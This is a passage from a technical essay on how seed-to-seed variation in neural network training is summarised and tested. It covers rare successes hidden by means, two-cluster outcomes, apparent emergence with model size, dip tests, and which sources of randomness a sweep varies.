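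These papers also show how later work can omit a rare success. Hupkes and colleagues write that their search confirms the original finding that ordinary recurrent networks "cannot solve the lookup table task". Baan and colleagues cite the same study when they write that such networks cannot generalise compositionally without guidance, although their introduction says, more carefully, "rarely, if ever". The original study had found hundreds of ordinary networks that passed 90% on withheld inputs. "Cannot" is defensible for new pairs, but on withheld inputs it describes only the typical run. The new experiments gave no reason to doubt the stronger wording, because with a success rate of 0.75%, a handful of ordinary runs would almost certainly all fail.

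Later researchers made the task harder. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) trained networks on chains of up to five functions and tested them on chains of nine or ten. It reported that no earlier network was known to have perfect accuracy on that version. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small Transformers on chains of two to six random tables and tested them on chains absent from training. Models that learned to write out every intermediate result were nearly perfect, while models trained only on final answers scored 0%.

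Pruthi and colleagues report averages over five seeds. An average of exactly 0% shows that all five runs failed, because no run can score below zero to offset a success. An average of 20% would be much harder to interpret.

### How the average hides a success

Suppose that a share p of runs succeed, with an average score of H, and that the rest fail, with an average score of L. Then

mean = (1 − p)L + pH = L + p(H − L).

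The successful runs raise the overall mean by their share of all runs times the gap between their mean and that of the failed runs. If that share is tiny, even a huge gap raises the overall mean only slightly.

In the 50,000-network sweep, p is 0.0075 and H must lie between 90 and 100. With H = 95, the remaining runs must have averaged

L = (19.60 − 0.0075 × 95) / (1 − 0.0075) = 19.03%.

Removing every success would therefore lower the mean by about 0.6 points, and removing all the networks above 80%, nearly three times as many, would lower it by about 1.4 points.

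More runs would not solve the problem, because the mean of 50,000 scores is already very precise. A reader who sees 19.60% doesn't know L, so they can't tell whether successes have raised the mean. The mean would be the same if every network scored 19.60%, or if 19.6% of them scored 100% and the rest scored zero.

In a small sweep, a single success can badly distort the mean. Five failures would average about 19%, but one success among five runs would raise the average to about 34%, which is not close to any of the five networks' scores. Usually none of the five would succeed, so the mean of a few seeds tends to be close to the most common outcome, as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) notes.

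Rare failures go unnoticed in the same way. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards by trial and error, 250 times per setting. In a simulated moon landing, one setting produced mostly good runs and a long tail of bad ones. Someone who trained only three times would most likely report the average of the good runs and miss that the algorithm was unstable.

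### What other summaries show

The same successes affect other common summaries in different ways. As an illustration, the table compares 50,000 failing runs with a sweep of the same size in which 0.75% of runs succeed. It assumes that the failing runs' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and that every success scores 95%.

| Summary | Failures only | With 0.75% successes |
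|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.0% | 19.6% |
| Median (the middle score) | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| Mode (the most common score) | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half) | 19.0% | 19.1% |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 9.1–28.9% | 9.2–29.3% |
| Standard deviation | 6.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Maximum | about 44% | 95% |
| Share of runs above 90% | 0% | 0.75% |

The real scores were less tidy, since another 1.25% of the networks landed between 80% and 90%.

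The median depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the successes had scored 45% instead of 95%. The mode stays at the peak of the larger group.

The standard deviation reacts more strongly, because it squares each run's distance from the mean. For two groups,

variance = (1 − p)s² + p(1 − p)(H − L)²,

where s is the standard deviation among the failures and the successes all have the same score. The second term alone is about 43 here, more than the 36 that the failures would have on their own. But readers see only the total. A standard deviation of 8.9 points could equally come from one slightly wider bell curve, in which no network would ever reach 95%.

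People often report the mean plus or minus one standard deviation as the range of typical results. When results form two tight groups, this range always misses the smaller one. If a fraction p of networks score near H and the rest score near a lower value L, the top of the range is about L + [p + √(p(1 − p))](H − L), which is below H whenever p is less than one half. Likewise, when failures are the minority, the bottom of the range is above L.

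For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two reinforcement learning algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. One of the algorithms, PPO, failed to learn to swing a pendulum upright in 30% of its runs, with scores near zero. Those scores fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

Confidence intervals around a mean are even less suitable for this purpose. They measure how precisely we know the mean, and they shrink as we add runs, however much the runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood call it a misuse to report them as a measure of variation.

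Occasionally the mean and standard deviation are enough to reconstruct the individual runs. Korrel and colleagues tested versions of their network with some components removed, and for one version they report 66.67 ± 47.14% on all three test sets. Two perfect runs and one that scored zero would give exactly those figures, even though none of the three scored close to 67%.

The maximum is the only conventional summary in the table that clearly shows the successes. But it would still be 95% with one success instead of 375, so it gives almost no information about p.

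Comparing methods by their maximum is also a problem because "train N times and keep the best" is a different method from "train once", as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). A sweep of N runs is only one trial of the first method, so measuring how well it works would require repeating the whole sweep.

Agarwal and colleagues also found published comparisons distorted by the use of maximum scores. The reported score for an algorithm called CURL was its best from ten evaluations during training, while its rival DER was scored in the usual way. When they used DER's best score too, it was far above CURL's.

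### What the interquartile mean is good for

The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. If fewer than a quarter of runs succeed, it excludes every success. In the example above, raising the success rate to 25% would lift the ordinary mean from 19% to 38%, but the interquartile mean would rise only to about 22%, and only because better failures would move into the middle half.

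Agarwal and colleagues recommended this measure for a different problem. Reinforcement learning researchers typically test an algorithm on dozens of video games, with only three to ten runs per game, and want one number to summarise its performance. The ordinary mean is a poor choice because a few games can dominate it. Two algorithms in their comparison scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. The median is not sensitive enough, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it.

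The interquartile mean avoids both problems. It averages the middle half of the scores from all games and runs, so extreme games lose their influence. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. With medians, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. With the interquartile mean, they needed far fewer runs for both. The median was also biased in small samples. For one algorithm, its expected value changed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, compared with 0.006 for the interquartile mean.

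These are good reasons to use the interquartile mean when comparing how well algorithms typically do across many tasks. They don't apply to the study of rare outcomes on one task, where the extreme runs are what matter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point about DQN, which occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment tested. Some trained agents flew off into space instead of landing, and others learned to jump off a cliff immediately. Dropping those runs would make DQN look better than it is, and the paper advises that the interquartile mean is most useful across collections of environments.

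Researchers use trimmed averages within single environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compared five training methods in four environments, with nine seeds each. For each method, it discarded the two best and two worst seeds and averaged the other five. The stated reason was that the scores were heavy-tailed or bimodal in several settings. Trimming sensibly prevents a single odd run from deciding a comparison of typical performance, but a method that succeeded in two runs out of nine could receive the same score as one that never succeeded.

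### Performance profiles

Instead of choosing one number, Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the whole distribution as a performance profile. For a single task with n runs, it is

F(τ) = (number of runs with scores above τ) / n,

drawn for every possible score τ. Apart from how it treats exact ties, this is the estimated success rate for every possible success threshold. The 50,000-network study gives two points on such a curve, 2% at a threshold of 80% and 0.75% at 90%. The three success rates that Yang and Park's city experiment produced at different thresholds are points on another.

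A profile also shows the mean as the area under the curve, provided no score is negative. The curve crosses a height of one half at the median. If the scores form two separate groups, the curve falls steeply at the scores of the failures, runs flat across the gap at height p, and drops to zero at the scores of the successes. In the example above, the flat part is 76 points wide but only 0.0075 high, so its area is about 0.6 points, which is the amount the successes add to the mean.

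For this reason, a rare success can be hard to see even in a profile. On a plot ten centimetres tall, the flat part would be less than a millimetre above the axis. Using a logarithmic vertical scale or printing the number of successful runs next to the curve would make the success visible.

Combining tasks hides a rare success further. Agarwal and colleagues designed their profiles for collections of games, and they average the curves over all the games. If an algorithm succeeded in 0.75% of runs on only one of 26 games, the success would appear in the combined profile at a height of 0.03%. Drawing a separate curve for each task avoids this, but Tanaka and Mahmood object that they would need more than a hundred plots for their own two algorithms and 59 tasks.

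They propose a single number for each task, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles divided by the range of possible scores. This measure would have revealed the failed pendulum runs, which made up 30% of the total. They chose those percentiles so that one outlier could not change the result, so the measure would also miss successes that occur in only 0.75% of runs. Their method for plotting training runs is more useful here. It draws every run as a faint line and highlights only the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so a single success in a sweep of 100 runs would still be visible.

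## Why do outcomes fall into separate groups, and what changes the odds?

Runs of the same setup can fall into separate groups because several rules may fit the training data equally well, and which one a run learns depends partly on chance. Researchers can change the odds by changing the training data or the size of the network. The odds often shift gradually, but someone who trains only one network of each size may see an ability appear suddenly and wrongly conclude that smaller networks can't learn it.

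### Two rules for forming a question

In one example, a network reads an English statement and must turn it into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. It should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

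In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small Transformers on questions that fit both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. Their out-of-distribution test contained only sentences on which the rules disagree, so a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. Both kinds of network score 100% in-distribution.

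The networks also practised a second task, repeating a statement. Some of these statements had centre embedding, meaning a clause in the middle of the main clause, like "who doesn't sing" above. When Qin and colleagues left such statements out, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions. The networks strongly favoured that rule when all the repeated statements had centre embedding. The question examples were the same both times, so the difference came from the repetition task.

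They then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of centre-embedded and simpler statements. To measure how steady each run was, they tested it every 2,000 steps and averaged the change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one test to the next:

instability = (1/T) × Σ |accuracyₜ − accuracyₜ₋₁|,

where T is the number of tests. Every stable run ended at 100% or 0%. With 10% simpler statements in the mixture, the stable runs split between the two. Other runs swung back and forth during training and often finished somewhere in the middle.

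The two clusters were clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. That is reasonable for finding out which rules exist, but a success rate has to include every run. Suppose that 20 of 50 runs reach 100%, 10 end at 0%, and 20 never settle. If the unstable runs all miss the success threshold, the success rate is 40%, but counting only the stable runs would give 67%. Whether an unstable run passes may also depend on the step at which training stops.

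More varied data also made networks follow a general rule, and the balance of the data determined which one. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the statements were of the simpler kind, more variety among the remaining 1% made networks settle on the linear rule.

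*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a related effect of variety. Models trained with a vocabulary of only 100 symbols could fail when a test reversed the symbols' usual roles. Models trained with a larger vocabulary learned the underlying rule and still succeeded.

### Separate basins

The weights of networks that follow different rules can also lie in separate regions. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a landscape, where height is the loss and training moves downhill. Basins are low regions separated by ridges of higher loss.

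Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for ridges between the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took two models with weights A and B, and measured the loss of blends of the two:

blend(α) = αA + (1 − α)B, for α between 0 and 1.

If the models share a basin, the loss of the blends should not rise above the level expected from the two ends. The height of a barrier is the largest excess:

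barrier = max over α of [loss(blend(α)) − α·loss(A) − (1 − α)·loss(B)].

Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the 100 models into two groups. This required only ordinary, in-distribution sentences. On sentence pairs that expose the word-overlap shortcut, the 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6%, and none scored above about 16%. The other 88 averaged 30.1%. On ordinary sentences, the two groups scored almost the same, at 83.9% and 84.4%. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group made some use of grammar.

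More training does not always move a model to the better group. Among 100 further models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions, some near the boundary drifted towards the better group late in training, while those well inside either group moved deeper into it. The strategy therefore seems to be set early in some runs, and a researcher might be able to predict the outcome before training ends.

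In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found that the groups differ in the later layers of the network. They took the ten best and ten worst of McCoy and colleagues' models on the shortcut test, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joins in the early layers lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences very little. When the join came after about three-quarters of the layers, combining a good model with a bad one lowered accuracy significantly, but combining two models from the same group did not. The models apparently built up similar information about the sentences but used it differently in the final layers.

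Basins don't always produce two neat clusters of scores. Scores in the larger BERT group had a standard deviation of 11 points, and its members near the boundary behaved a little more like the other group. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths of almost constant loss between the groups, so the ridges block only the straight line between two models.

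A separate group can be very small. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 BERT models to recognise ungrammatical sentences, ridges separated one model from the rest, and that model had the best out-of-distribution score. With one case in 48, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of such models is about 0.05% to 11%.

### Gradual odds and sudden jumps

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Most evidence for such jumps comes from one run at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, instead reports up to 250 runs at each size.

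In one experiment, they trained Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Like Zhou and colleagues, they wrote the answers in reverse and labelled matching digits. They trained 200 networks of each size, varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier symbols to use. The smallest networks all failed on the 40-digit sums. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster.

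As the networks grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high at a single size. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that every failed run scores 0% and every successful run scores 90%:

| Network size | Success rate | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
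| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 49.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Between sizes 3 and 4, the success rate rises by only 10 points, but the most common score rises by 90. A researcher who trained one network of each size would see a single clean jump about 40% of the time, and it could come at any size from 2 to 6. In almost all other cases, the scores would go up and down as size increased. Two laboratories with identical success rates could therefore report jumps at quite different sizes.

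Zhao and colleagues found this variety in a counting task in which a network given 5 and 9, for example, had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained 250 networks of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers, tested them on sequences of 60, and traced each seed across the sizes. Seed 93 gave the sharpest jump and seed 205 the smoothest climb, but neither seed is special. A seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the common practice of using the same seed at every size does not reduce the effect of luck on the comparison.

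Larger networks can have lower odds of success. When Zhao and colleagues added heads to four-layer networks on the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose. Average accuracy among successful runs (those above 50%) improved throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the success rate.

They also ran the question task again, with 80 runs per setting. This time the average itself jumped from near 0% to about 80% when centre-embedded sentences reached 10% of the statements to repeat, though some runs still scored 0%. Testing more closely spaced mixtures might show a steep but gradual climb. Even when all the statements had centre embedding, some runs learned the linear rule.

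Size had a different effect in this task. With 90% centre-embedded statements, the three-layer networks' scores formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

### Evidence from language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it by replacing the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones in Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They then trained the model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They report 80 runs per mixture.

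For the model with half a billion weights, the share of MMLU questions in the mixture changed the odds:

| Share of MMLU questions | Scores of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | All around or above 25% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so a score near zero means the model had not relearned how to answer in the required form. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mixture, the larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, consistently scored around or above the guessing level. However, it made five passes through the data and the smaller model only two, so size may not explain the whole difference. The experiment is evidence that learning can be all or nothing, but it does not measure generalisation to a new kind of input, because the training mixture contained the skill the model had to relearn.

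Replacing a few layers only approximates independent pretraining. All 80 runs inherited the remaining layers from one original model, including whatever those layers had already learned about multiple-choice questions, so the experiment could not capture differences that arise early in pretraining. Its success rates therefore apply to retraining this particular model, and models trained from scratch could have quite different rates.

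Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, checked the idea on separate pretraining runs from Pythia, a set of openly available language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, a model had to finish repeating a string it had just read. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also generally learned earlier.

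Ten runs per model size are too few to show how smoothly the odds of success rise, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The main test also used only one prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts on the ten largest models, each trained from a different seed, only seven got all of them right.

They also investigated what changes when a model starts to succeed at a task. They took the last saved model that failed and copied into it the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the next saved model, which succeeded. This recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier model could already do much of the necessary computation, but its heads were attending to the wrong positions.

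Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern separately, so a network with more heads has more chances to find one. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of H heads has an independent probability q of finding the pattern, and that one head is enough. Then

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᴴ.

If q is 10%, the success rate is 57% with 8 heads and 81% with 16. Real heads are not independent, and several often have to work together, but the formula shows how the odds can rise smoothly with size even if each run finds the pattern either suddenly or not at all.

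### Could the scoring create the clusters?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many apparent jumps come from strict scoring. An exact-match test gives credit only if every symbol of an answer is right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability q, and errors are independent, its accuracy on answers of L symbols is approximately

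accuracy = qᴸ.

If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 40-digit answer right 1.5% of the time. This rises to 45% when per-digit accuracy is 98%, and to 96% when it is 99.9%. A steady improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden leap in whole-answer accuracy. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that is either 0 or 1.

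Their argument was about models of different sizes, but it applies equally to seeds. If the per-digit error rates of many runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 50%, with no clusters, 38% of the runs would score above 90% exact match on 40-digit answers and 26% would score below 10%. Only 36% would score in between. So two clusters of exact-match scores are weak evidence that the networks themselves come in two kinds.

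To answer this objection, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss. For each sum in the addition test, they took the highest loss on any single symbol of the answer, and then averaged over all the sums:

error = average over sums of (max over symbols of loss).

This measure changes smoothly with the network's probabilities and has no cut-off between right and wrong. The runs still formed two clusters at the sizes where their accuracy scores did. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out, and even the clearest case had only a wide bump in a long tail.

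Using a continuous measure does not by itself show whether the groups are real, since qᴸ is a continuous function of q and still pushes scores to the extremes. Average loss per digit distorts the results differently, and would give the imaginary runs above a single peak near zero with a long tail. Finding two clusters in both accuracy and loss is therefore more convincing than finding them in accuracy alone.

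The Qwen2.5 experiment strengthens the reply. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs' losses on MMLU also formed separate clusters. With 5%, the losses formed clusters even among runs that all had accuracy close to zero, so strict scoring had hidden a difference between runs. The training losses of the 80 runs formed one smooth peak, so the runs were all about equally good at predicting their training text but differed in one particular skill.

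Other studies had already found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported sudden improvements on three tasks even with partial credit, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found the same tipping point on MMLU when it used the probability of the correct answer. Neither result shows whether runs of the same size form clusters. Testing that requires many seeds and a way to distinguish two real peaks from random bumps in a histogram.

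### Testing for two peaks

Zhao and colleagues used the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced to measure how far a set of results departs from having a single peak. Let F(x) be the share of runs with scores of at most x. The test finds the single-peaked distribution G that fits F most closely, and measures the largest remaining gap:

dip = min over single-peaked G of [max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|].

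The test then compares this dip with the dips in random samples from a flat distribution, which is the single-peaked case that is hardest to tell from two peaks in large samples. A small p-value means a single peak would rarely produce a dip this large. For the MMLU loss with 10% MMLU questions, the p-value was below 0.001. Clustering was also significant in the loss on the question task, with 90% centre-embedded statements.

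The dip test has little power to detect rare outcomes, so failing to find a second peak is very weak evidence against one. If a small share of runs forms a tight cluster far from the rest, the dip statistic is only about half that share. To be significant at the usual 5% level, it must exceed roughly 0.5/√n, where n is the number of runs. The smaller cluster must therefore contain at least about 1/√n of the runs, which is 11% when n is 80 and 7% when n is 200. Detecting a 1% cluster would take around 10,000 runs, even though a single perfect score among failures would be obvious in a histogram.

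Clusters that lie close together are also hard to detect. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* describes a simulation with 31,000 points, half from each of two bell curves of equal width. The test reliably found two peaks only when the centres were at least about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Below two standard deviations, the combined curve has only one peak, so this kind of test cannot find a second.

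Some researchers use the bimodality coefficient instead. In large samples it is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis,

where skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. Values above 5/9 supposedly indicate two peaks. But Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give an example in which a lopsided distribution with one peak passes this mark, and even scores higher than a similar one with two. This is a serious weakness in a seed sweep, where a few unusually good runs can make the scores very lopsided without forming a cluster. Pfister and colleagues recommend using both tests and looking at the distribution itself when they disagree.

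### When no run succeeds

In the addition experiment, the high cluster appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues report that it first appeared at three layers when they varied depth, and at two heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity, the smallest network that can learn the task. Smaller networks never succeed, and most runs above the minimum may still fail until the network is considerably larger. One run per size would therefore usually overestimate the minimum, because it tends to find the size at which success becomes common.

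The minimum number of layers is uncertain even with 200 runs per size. An appendix to the same paper lists the two-layer addition networks among those with the clearest split into two clusters, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of three layers.

Counting is a sharper example. None of the one-layer networks could count to the longer length, however wide they were, although all were nearly perfect in-distribution. With two layers and eight heads per layer, about 75% of runs succeeded. Such a large change from one added layer suggests a limit on what one layer can do. It also shows that success rates don't always rise gradually, since depth can only increase by whole layers.

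Still, if 250 runs of one size all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%. Failure at every width makes a rare exception less plausible but does not rule it out.

Zhao and colleagues also attribute the results of the three-layer question networks to a lack of capacity, but the evidence for this is weaker. They write that "few seeds" reached 100%. If even one of these networks truly learned the hierarchical rule, three layers are enough to represent it, and the other runs failed for a different reason.

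A network can be large enough for a task and still fail to learn it. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer Transformers on a task with 16 input bits, where every output bit depended on whether an odd number of eight particular input bits were ones. Ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias that pointed each attention head towards the right bits, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Because the bias was outside help, this does not strictly prove that ordinary weights could do the same, but it suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the right pattern. On an easier version of the task, one-layer networks reliably succeeded while networks with 8 or 12 layers failed, so too little capacity is unlikely to explain those failures.

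*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) describes a similar split in networks that learn algebra by trial and error. The networks were trained with the same code, data and settings but different seeds. Some learned to solve several kinds of equation, while others stalled after learning the easiest kind. The researchers looked for neurons that had stopped responding, a common sign of lost capacity, and found none in either group.

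Before claiming that a small model cannot do something, researchers should also check that its score is really zero. Schaeffer and colleagues retested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems that the smaller ones had seemed to fail completely. With many more test questions, every model scored above chance, so the smaller models had some ability that the original test had too few questions to detect.

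## Which sources of randomness must a sweep vary?

A seed usually fixes several random choices at once, so a sweep over seeds shows that chance affected the outcome but not which choice was responsible. Researchers can find out by holding some choices fixed and varying the rest. In some setups, the order of the training examples alone can determine whether training succeeds, while in others the outcome depends on a particular combination of order and starting weights. A sweep meant to estimate how often a new training run succeeds should therefore vary every random choice that would differ between new runs.

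Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image networks to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. They fine-tuned published networks, which had already learned from photographs and captions, on one kind of object and tested them on three other kinds. Every run of a given design started from the same pretrained weights, and they state that the only randomness was in how the training pictures were grouped into batches.

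The paper's best setup was a Transformer fine-tuned on random squiggles. Most of its five seeds scored nearly 100% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, but one did much worse on all three. In the next best setup, which used a different network design and handwritten characters, two of the five seeds scored well below the rest. The main results give only the median of five seeds, which is between 96.7% and 99.1% for the squiggle networks, so the failed run appears only in a footnote and an appendix.

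One of the five runs with identical starting weights failed, so identical weights did not guarantee success. This result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Rounding differences may also have contributed to the failure, because fixing the starting weights does not fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

### Starting weights against data order

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-Large on four language tasks, with separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order. On three tasks they trained every combination of 25 sets of starting weights and 25 data orders, and on the fourth every combination of 15 and 15, for 2,100 runs in total. The starting weights varied only in the new final layer, which has 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights. The rest always began from the same pretrained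 values.

The starting weights and the data order mattered about equally. On a task about recognising paraphrases, the scores of all 625 runs had a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The standard deviation still averaged 5.8 points among runs with the same starting weights and 5.9 among runs with the same data order. Fixing either choice removed at most about a tenth of the variance, so most of the variation came from the particular combination of the two or from something that neither seed controlled.

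Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others, based on tests of the best seed against the worst on each task. These tests are too lenient because they compare the two extremes. With 25 equally good seeds, such a test would typically give a p-value of about 0.005. Five of the eight reported p-values are between 0.003 and 0.033, which is roughly what chance would give. Better evidence is that one set of starting weights ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which would rarely happen by chance.

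Later studies repeated the comparison in other settings. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights from scratch, five for each combination of random choices. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 image classifiers for each source of randomness, and Dufour and colleagues did something similar with their image generators. The table gives the standard deviation between runs when only one source varied and when all of them varied.

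| Study and measure | Starting weights | Data order | Rounding only | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues, paraphrase score (points) | 5.9 | 5.8 | – | 6.1 |
| Summers and Dinneen, accuracy (points) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute*, loss | 0.0076 | 0.0072 | – | 0.0082 |
| Dufour and colleagues, FID | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Varying several sources of randomness together scatters the runs little more than varying one. If the variances from the four sources that Summers and Dinneen tested (the fourth was random alteration of the pictures) added together, the combined standard deviation would have been √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.22² + 0.23²), or 0.47 points, but they measured 0.26. A second source adds little because changing a single weight already scatters the runs about as widely as new starting weights do.

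Part of the agreement in their row also comes from the test set. With 10% errors on 10,000 images, Jordan's shortcut gives about 0.2 percentage points of noise from chance successes and failures on individual images. Any source of randomness that makes networks miss different images will produce that much spread, whether or not it changes how they generalise.

Out-of-distribution scores are more informative for deciding which sources of randomness to vary. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* compared the range of scores across three data orders with the range across three sets of starting weights on a bracket-matching task. The two ranges had similar distributions over the settings tested.

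Yang and Park tested whether starting weights or data order alone could explain the lucky runs in their city experiment. They paired the starting weights from each of ten seeds with the data orders from the other nine, which gave 90 new pretraining runs. Starting weights alone did not explain success, because those from good runs did not continue to do well with other orders. The best seed originally scored about 0.41, but its starting weights averaged 0.15 with other orders, and its order averaged 0.18 with other starting weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, higher than any of the seeds they came from.

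Across the ten seeds, the correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its starting weights in other combinations was −0.12. The equivalent correlation for data order was 0.02. With only ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.70 to 0.55, so the starting weights could still have a moderate influence. Each combination also had only one run, so some of the apparent effect of the combination could be due to rounding, which would also change the result of a repeat run.

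### When a sweep fixes something by accident

A seed setting does not always control all the randomness in a training program. According to the appendix of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not data shuffling, so all three runs in each group used the same batches in the same order. The appendix describes the reported standard deviations as a lower bound, on the grounds that shuffling would only widen them.

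That is true on average but not in every case, and it matters more for rare outcomes. The success rate of a setup is an average over data orders d:

p = average over d of Pr(success | d).

Suppose that a network generalises in 20% of runs under one data order in ten, and never under the other nine. The overall success rate is 2%. If a sweep fixes one of the nine bad orders, every run will fail, however many starting weights it tries. If it fixes the good one, about 20% of runs will succeed, and the scores will vary more than they would if each run shuffled the data. Adding runs would not bring either result closer to 2%.

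Fixing a source of randomness is still useful for learning its effect, as in the lookup-table study's reruns from fixed starting weights, but the resulting rate applies only to the fixed choice.

### Same seed, different processor

Rounding is the hardest source to control, and the table shows that it had a large effect in one study and almost none in another. In July 2026, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, by Yoshiyuki Ootani, measured how rounding affects whether a run succeeds or fails outright. Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Ootani used a Transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to retrain hundreds of times on an ordinary processor.

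The network had to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum (7 + 5 gives 2). A run counted as a success if its best accuracy on withheld sums reached 70%. Ootani trained 300 seeds with 1, 4 and 16 CPU threads. The number of threads affects only the order in which the CPU adds numbers, and 4 and 16 threads gave results identical to the last bit, so the useful comparison is between 1 and 4. A second experiment trained 100 other runs on both a CPU and a GPU, with a different training setting that made success more common.

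| Change | Successes before | Successes after | Failure became success | Success became failure | Total flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread to 4 | 74 of 300 | 81 of 300 | 28 | 21 | 49 |
| CPU to GPU | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

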